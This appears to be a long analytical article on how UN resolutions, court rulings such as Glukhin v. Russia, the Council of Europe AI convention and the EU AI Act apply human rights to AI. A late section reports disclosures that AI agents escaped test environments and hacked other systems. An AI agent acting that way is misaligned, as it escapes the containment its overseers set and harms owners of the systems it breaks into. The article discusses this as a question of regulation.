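In 2015 the Assembly credited digital technologies with enabling access to information, free expression, and freedom of assembly and association. The first draft of the 2025 text kept those words, but negotiators soon cut them, so the human rights section of resolution 80/173 does not mention assembly or association. Critics found the same omission in the Council's resolution 63/15 a year later.

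### Four revisions in five weeks

The 2012 sentence kept the same wording in every draft of the 2025 text. In the UN General Assembly's *Zero Draft*, the starting point for negotiations, it opened a short paragraph, and the life-cycle pledge came in the next one. The first revision, of 7 November 2025, combined the two paragraphs. The second revision, of 3 December, did not change the combined paragraph, but its introduction added a reference to a "human-centric approach" to the life cycle of digital technologies. Many of the later changes to the human rights section came in the third revision, of 11 December. The fourth revision, of 13 December, softened the section on AI.

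| Subject | Zero draft | Final text | Revision that made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's possible harm to human rights | "concerns about the potential negative impacts" | Omitted | First |
| Origin of the 2012 sentence | Assembly resolution 69/166 | None given | Third |
| Law that applies across the life cycle | "international human rights law" | "international law, including international human rights law" | Third |
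| Human rights treaties | Six named | "other relevant human rights treaties" | Third |
| Human rights defenders | Named among those to safeguard | Omitted | Third |
| Advice from the UN human rights office | "acknowledge" | "note" | Fourth |
| The Compact's approach to AI governance | "reaffirm" | "note" | Fourth |
| Scientific panel on AI | "welcome" | "note" | Fourth |

Diplomats choose these verbs carefully. To "reaffirm" something is to commit to it again, while to "note" it expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The negotiators made a similar change in the preamble. Earlier drafts reaffirmed the Compact by name, but from the third revision on, the preamble only welcomes the holding of the summit that adopted the Pact. The editing also left awkward wording in the paragraph about the scientific panel, where the Assembly now notes "the establishment" of "the work that is under way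 to establish" it.

The longer reference to international law could help either side in a dispute over human rights. It brings in other rules that protect people, such as refugee law, but also the UN Charter principles of sovereignty and non-interference, which governments often cite when they reject criticism of their human rights record.

Some changes strengthened the text. The zero draft accepted "targeted surveillance technologies" only under the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality. The first revision dropped this requirement, but the third restored it without the word "targeted", so it also applies to mass surveillance. The third revision also based the right to privacy on the Covenant, a binding treaty, whereas the first two had cited the Universal Declaration.

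The zero draft asked states to refrain from "undue restrictions, such as Internet shutdowns", unlawful surveillance or censorship. The final version of this passage is narrower because it no longer mentions censorship, but firmer because it drops "undue" and asks states to refrain from "Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access". Unlike the Council's wording, it does not limit this request to measures that violate international law.

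A more important loss was in the paragraph on permitted limits to rights. The zero draft required limits to respect "necessity, proportionality and legality", which closely matches the three-part test. The first revision removed those words, and they were never restored. The remaining text uses the language of Article 29, which allows legal limits that serve morality, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society. A government that filters political content could cite this paragraph more easily than the zero draft's version, but if it has ratified the Covenant, it must still pass the stricter three-part test.

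The drafts do not record which governments asked for which changes. According to the UN General Assembly's record, the Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 17 December 2025, so there is no list of votes either.

### Whether the 2025 text applies the sentence to AI

Resolution 80/173 does not expressly apply the 2012 sentence to AI. Paragraph 70 begins with the sentence, recalls resolution 78/213, and pledges to uphold international law throughout the life cycle of "digital and emerging technologies". The human rights section does not mention AI. The four paragraphs on AI cover training, access to computing power and the UN's new bodies, without referring to human rights. Resolution 78/265, which the Assembly had adopted without a vote 21 months earlier, offered wording for applying the sentence to AI, but the negotiators did not use it in either section.

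In a paragraph about jobs, the Assembly gives "automation, robotics and artificial intelligence" as examples of emerging technologies, so on the resolution's own terms the pledge in paragraph 70 must cover AI. Paragraph 70 has no exception for military technology, although a review of digital development would be a weak basis for an argument about weapons.

A more practical difficulty is that the pledge's stated purpose is to let "users" benefit safely, but when a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the user is the bank, not the applicant. The paragraph's next sentence suits such cases better. In it, governments commit to safeguards against "any adverse impact on human rights" from the use of these technologies, which would cover effects on an applicant who may never have seen the software.

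### The committee vote of November 2026

In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) cites a UN press release on the 13 resolutions that the committee approved. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, citing the news agency TASS, reported 42 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft. The committee's approval is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, but all member states vote in both bodies.

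The rights language is unlikely to have caused the split. According to Govorit Moskva, the draft requires respect for human rights at every stage of developing and using AI and, like resolution 78/265, covers only non-military uses. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reports that the draft also supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. These provisions are close to what the Assembly had previously adopted without a vote.

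EconoTimes describes the dispute as one over the UN's role in discussions of AI. The draft affirms that the UN should bring countries together for those discussions, which the Russian account calls a leading role. According to the state broadcaster Vesti, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Chumakov, said the supporters wanted a digital future without the "dictates" of certain countries and corporations. The text may also have lost some votes because Russia sponsored it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

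The 79 states in favour hold differing positions on human rights. China and India, which had dissociated themselves from the Council's resolution 53/29, voted for the draft. Brazil, a sponsor of both 53/29 and 78/265, and Egypt, which had just led the work on 63/15, also voted for it.

A year earlier, the WSIS+20 negotiators had similarly left the 2012 sentence unchanged through four revisions while downgrading the references to the scientific panel, the Compact and the UN human rights office. Governments can easily agree to the sentence because each interprets it for itself. They have much more reason to bargain over panels, UN offices and forums, because a panel or UN office can publish an interpretation that a government dislikes, and a forum gives influence to whoever sets its agenda.

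## Whether existing human rights are a suitable baseline for AI governance

The value of the 2012 sentence for AI depends on how bodies other than governments, such as courts, interpret it. Under a rights baseline, existing human rights law is the minimum standard for a new technology, and legislators add special rules where that law falls short.

### Why start from existing law

More than 170 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so most governments already owe people privacy, free expression and equal treatment, whether or not AI is involved. Governments don't need to negotiate these duties again, and a replacement would be hard to secure. The experts Shany consulted for the 2025 proposal for an AI bill of rights broadly agreed that a global AI treaty is unlikely and would probably be heavily diluted if it were adopted.

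Human rights law does not depend on any one technology. The ban on arbitrary interference with privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies equally to an officer who steams open letters and to software that scans millions of messages. Because the software can do far more damage, a court has reason to demand a stronger justification for its use, and it can do so under the same right.

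Rights treaties are also more precise than most AI principles. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the UN Human Rights Council's working group on business and human rights, counts more than 50 AI governance initiatives based on ethics, responsibility or safety. A company can promise "fairness" under many of these without committing to a definition. Shany points out that a rights treaty typically lists ten to thirty rights and often sets out what each right covers, what obligations the state has and when the state may restrict the right. Judges can then work through the three-part test in order.

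Access to human rights courts varies much more by region. Europe, the Americas and Africa have regional courts whose judgments bind states, but Asia has none. China, where companies build many of the leading AI models, has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

### Glukhin v. Russia

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty from 1950, to facial recognition. The Convention is separate from the Covenant but protects many of the same rights.

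On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found photographs and a video of the ride on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in them identified Glukhin, but the police had his name within two days, and a week after the ride they arrested him at an underground station. Russian law lets a person demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court ruled that the cardboard figure was such an object and fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros.

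Glukhin first had to show that the police had used facial recognition, which was difficult because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used it, because nobody offered another explanation for how quickly they identified him and the government did not deny its use. The government also cited in its defence the decree that provided for identification cameras in the underground.

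The judges found that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression. They doubted that anyone could have foreseen that displaying a cardboard figure required advance notice, but they assumed that the fine had a legal basis and a permitted aim, and asked whether it was necessary. Glukhin had blocked nobody and damaged nothing, and the Russian courts had treated the peacefulness of his protest as irrelevant.

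The judges then asked the same questions about private life. They found an interference even though Glukhin had been in a public place, because under the Court's earlier judgments a state interferes with private life when it stores data even on someone's public activities. Russian law gave the police some basis for their actions, but the judges had "strong doubts" about the law's quality. The law allowed the use of biometric data, such as measurements of a face, in connection with any court proceedings. It set no limits on whom the police could target, and the government pointed to no procedure for authorising a search.

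The Court again based its decision on whether the measure was necessary. It considered facial recognition particularly intrusive and held that using it live, on people as they pass a camera, requires the highest level of justification. The data also revealed a political opinion, which receives extra protection. The government's only justification was a minor offence that Russian law did not class as criminal. The Court unanimously found a second violation and awarded Glukhin 9,800 euros in damages, plus costs.

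Glukhin did not need a new law on facial recognition to win. The non-binding UN texts were also of some use. The European Court of Human Rights quoted a 2020 report by the High Commissioner among its relevant materials. That report applied the three-part test to facial recognition at protests.

But the judges in *Glukhin v. Russia* expressly declined to decide whether police may use facial recognition in general. On Cocito's (2024) reading, they called the technology highly intrusive but did not rule it out. The ruling came almost four years after the arrest. Russia had left the Convention in September 2022 and stopped answering the Court even earlier, so Glukhin had little prospect of collecting the money he was awarded. By 2022 Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition.

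### Rights with no offline counterpart

Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany (2021), in *It's the End of the (Offline) World as We Know It*, call the idea behind the 2012 sentence "normative equivalency" and doubt that it suits the particular problems of cyberspace. They argue for a wider framework that radically reinterprets existing rights and adds new rights and new holders of rights and duties. According to *Time for Digital Rights*, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy has also criticised the "same rights" idea as inadequate for the digital age.

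One of the new rights they discuss, the right not to be subject to an automated decision, shows where equivalency fails. Until recently, people made practically every decision about a loan or a prison sentence. Nobody needed a right to a human decision, so the main human rights treaties do not contain one.

In 2025 Shany extended the argument to AI and proposed seven rights. Existing law covers part of each:

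| Proposed right | Existing law that covers part of it | What Shany finds missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | Rights to health, education and the benefits of science | How good and how affordable the access must be |
| Privacy protection against harmful uses of AI | Right to privacy | Rules for training data and for sensitive facts that software infers |
| Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness | Ban on discrimination | Unfair treatment of groups that the law does not traditionally protect |
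| Transparency and explanation | Fair hearing, access to information | A general right, especially against private companies |
| Freedom from algorithmic manipulation | Freedom of thought and opinion | Influence that steers people without fully controlling them |
| A human decision and human contact | Fair trial, ban on degrading treatment | Most decisions made outside a courtroom |
| Accountability for harm | Right to an effective remedy | Who answers when many firms contributed to a system |

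The right to a human decision is the most novel of these. Shany would apply it to serious matters such as immigration status, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not to social media feeds. Software could still help if a person can genuinely review the result. The reasoning is partly practical, since a human may catch errors and bias, and partly about dignity. A program treats an applicant as a set of data, and Shany thinks being under a machine's authority may humiliate people. Even an entirely accurate system would leave the concern about dignity unresolved.

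Other lawyers think interpreting existing rights is enough. Some participants in Shany's consultations preferred to build on existing standards gradually, through court judgments and academic work. People who take this view often fear "rights inflation", where each new right weakens all the others. They also worry that by campaigning for new rights, advocates concede that the old ones do not apply, and that a government could cite this concession in court while the new rights are still being negotiated.

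Glukhin's case supports those who think existing rights can cover AI, because the judges interpreted a short article on private life as requiring detailed rules on facial recognition. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in October 2023, when it recognised "informational self-determination", a person's control over data about them, as a separate right. The UN Human Rights Council's working group thinks this right could help people harmed by AI.

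Shany replies that judges who stretch old treaties this far are making law without a democratic mandate and can provoke a political backlash, and also notes that courts have decided few cases on AI. The lack of cases is the more serious difficulty, because courts can only interpret rights in cases that people bring, and someone who never learns that software rejected their application can't challenge the decision. Interpretation could probably resolve most of the issues in the table in time, but only if people know when AI has affected them, so a firm right to notice and explanation would be the most useful addition.

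In practice the two sides are fairly close, because Shany's proposal would extend the baseline without replacing it. It would start with a non-binding text to guide the interpretation of existing treaties. The new rights would have limits much like those on existing rights, including the three-part test for most of them.

### Treaties bind states, but companies build the systems

Human rights treaties require states to control the companies that design and sell most AI, though they do not bind the companies themselves. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has held since at least 2004 that a state can violate the treaty by failing to protect people from private abuse. If a bank's software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity and the government does nothing, the applicants may have a claim against the government.

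The UN Human Rights Council's working group set out in 2025 what human rights require of states and businesses that buy AI. A government has the most power over a supplier before it signs the contract. In its standard tender documents, Chile asks suppliers to provide statistical measures of fairness and to analyse their models for bias. The Netherlands, by contrast, was already using a system called System Risk Indication to look for benefit fraud when a court stopped it in 2020. It has since set up a public register of government algorithms.

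A company starts human rights due diligence by listing all the AI systems it uses and the people each one could harm. It deals with the most serious harms first, taking into account how many people they affect and whether they can be undone. It then checks whether its measures worked and tells those affected. A single customer can rarely make a large developer change a product, so the working group recommends that customers act together. It also wants businesses and public authorities to bear the burden of proof when someone alleges harm from AI, which would have helped Glukhin because only the police knew the facts he had to prove.

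None of this is yet common practice. Many businesses told the working group that they were only beginning to identify AI's effects on rights, and some try to shift responsibility to others. Spain's football league, fined over biometric checks in stadiums, argued that it was not processing the data. The report also leaves out the firms that develop AI and deals mainly with "narrow" systems built for specific tasks, so it offers little guidance on the general-purpose models now in wide use.

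The duty to protect is therefore a sound legal answer, but it is incomplete in practice because it depends on governments to carry it out. A state that hosts a leading developer may see more benefit in attracting investment than in regulating. It is also uncertain how far the state's duty extends to people abroad who are harmed by the developer's product.

### Severe risks without an identified victim

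Rights law deals best with someone like Glukhin, a known person who has already been harmed. It is much less suited to a danger that might affect millions of people or nobody. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases in 2026 in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

A human rights lawyer assessing an AI incident would first look for a person whose rights had been violated. If an AI agent had read private messages, the people who wrote them could complain. If it had only taken over a company's server, perhaps no individual would have a claim, even though the incident might point to a far greater danger. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also does not specify how well engineers must isolate a test environment, or how capable a model must be before they need outside approval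 to run it.

Defenders of the baseline can point to the right to life in Article 6 of the Covenant. The Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies, and that a state may breach this duty even if nobody dies. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found Turkey responsible after methane exploded at a rubbish tip near Istanbul and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas almost two years earlier. The court held that states must regulate dangerous industrial activities, including by licensing and supervising them.

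The parallel with AI is reasonable but imperfect. After the companies' disclosures, governments can hardly call another escape unforeseeable. But the duty concerns threats to life, and an agent that breaks into a server does not necessarily endanger anyone, though it would if the server ran a hospital or a power grid. Even where the duty clearly applies, it requires a government to have adequate safety rules but does not specify what they should be. The judges in the Turkish case, for example, did not have to work out a safe level of methane. A judgment ten years after an irreversible disaster would also come too late to help.

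Türk addressed this gap in a speech to the Council in September 2026. He called for "red lines" and independent verification of AI safety, according to Arete News. He wanted governments that host AI companies or are part of their supply chains to set common limits, and said he would write to the companies urging them to reduce risks immediately. Verification is the more practical of the two demands, because without it governments depend on what companies choose to disclose.

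A red line also differs from the three-part test because it rules something out in advance, without weighing each case. The UN Human Rights Council's working group had proposed red lines for live remote facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. These are uses of AI against people, and human rights law provides a basis for objecting to each. A red line for an agent that escapes its test environment would have to describe what a system can do and how securely its developer contains it, so governments would need engineers as well as human rights lawyers to draft it.

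### Two laws that build on the baseline

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention requires activities throughout the life cycle of AI systems to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Shany, the treaty was not yet in force as of November 2025. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

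The convention stays close to existing human rights law and adds little detail. It requires "adequate" transparency and oversight but leaves each government to decide what is adequate. Its drafters considered a detailed list of rights, but people involved in the talks told Shany that agreement on one was not politically feasible. The UN Human Rights Council's working group criticised the convention's treatment of companies. It covers companies acting for public authorities, but governments may choose how far to apply its measures to other companies. It also has exemptions for national security and defence, much as resolution 78/265 leaves out military AI. A new committee will monitor the convention, rather than the Strasbourg court.

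The European Union's AI Act is far more specific. It bans some practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as scoring job applicants, and leaves most other AI unregulated. It will also require public bodies and some private firms to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including these assessments, to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

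Glukhin's arrest shows the difference between the two laws. The Act bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding a missing person. Glukhin's offence, failing to give notice of a demonstration with a cardboard figure, is not among them. An officer in the EU can therefore know before an arrest that using the technology in such a case is unlawful, whereas the Strasbourg judges established this almost four years after Glukhin's arrest. Under the convention, the same officer would have only general duties to respect privacy and provide safeguards.

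The Act's detailed rules do not guarantee protection, however. The working group pointed out that the Act allows companies to export systems that it bans at home, and exempts police and migration authorities from disclosing their use of high-risk systems in a public database. It also objected that the Act does not define which rights assessment results should stop a system from going ahead. Shany adds that much of the Act reads more like consumer protection than human rights law, and that it is not always clear which right a rule protects.

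Unlike rights treaties, the EU AI Act sets a technical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can check it before the model causes harm.

The escaped agents may become the first big test of these rules. Reuters reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. However, the exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. The Council of Europe's convention also exempts research, but not when testing could interfere with human rights. The convention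 is vaguer than the Act, but it may well be the better law on this point, because an agent that leaves its test environment can affect people who never agreed to the test.
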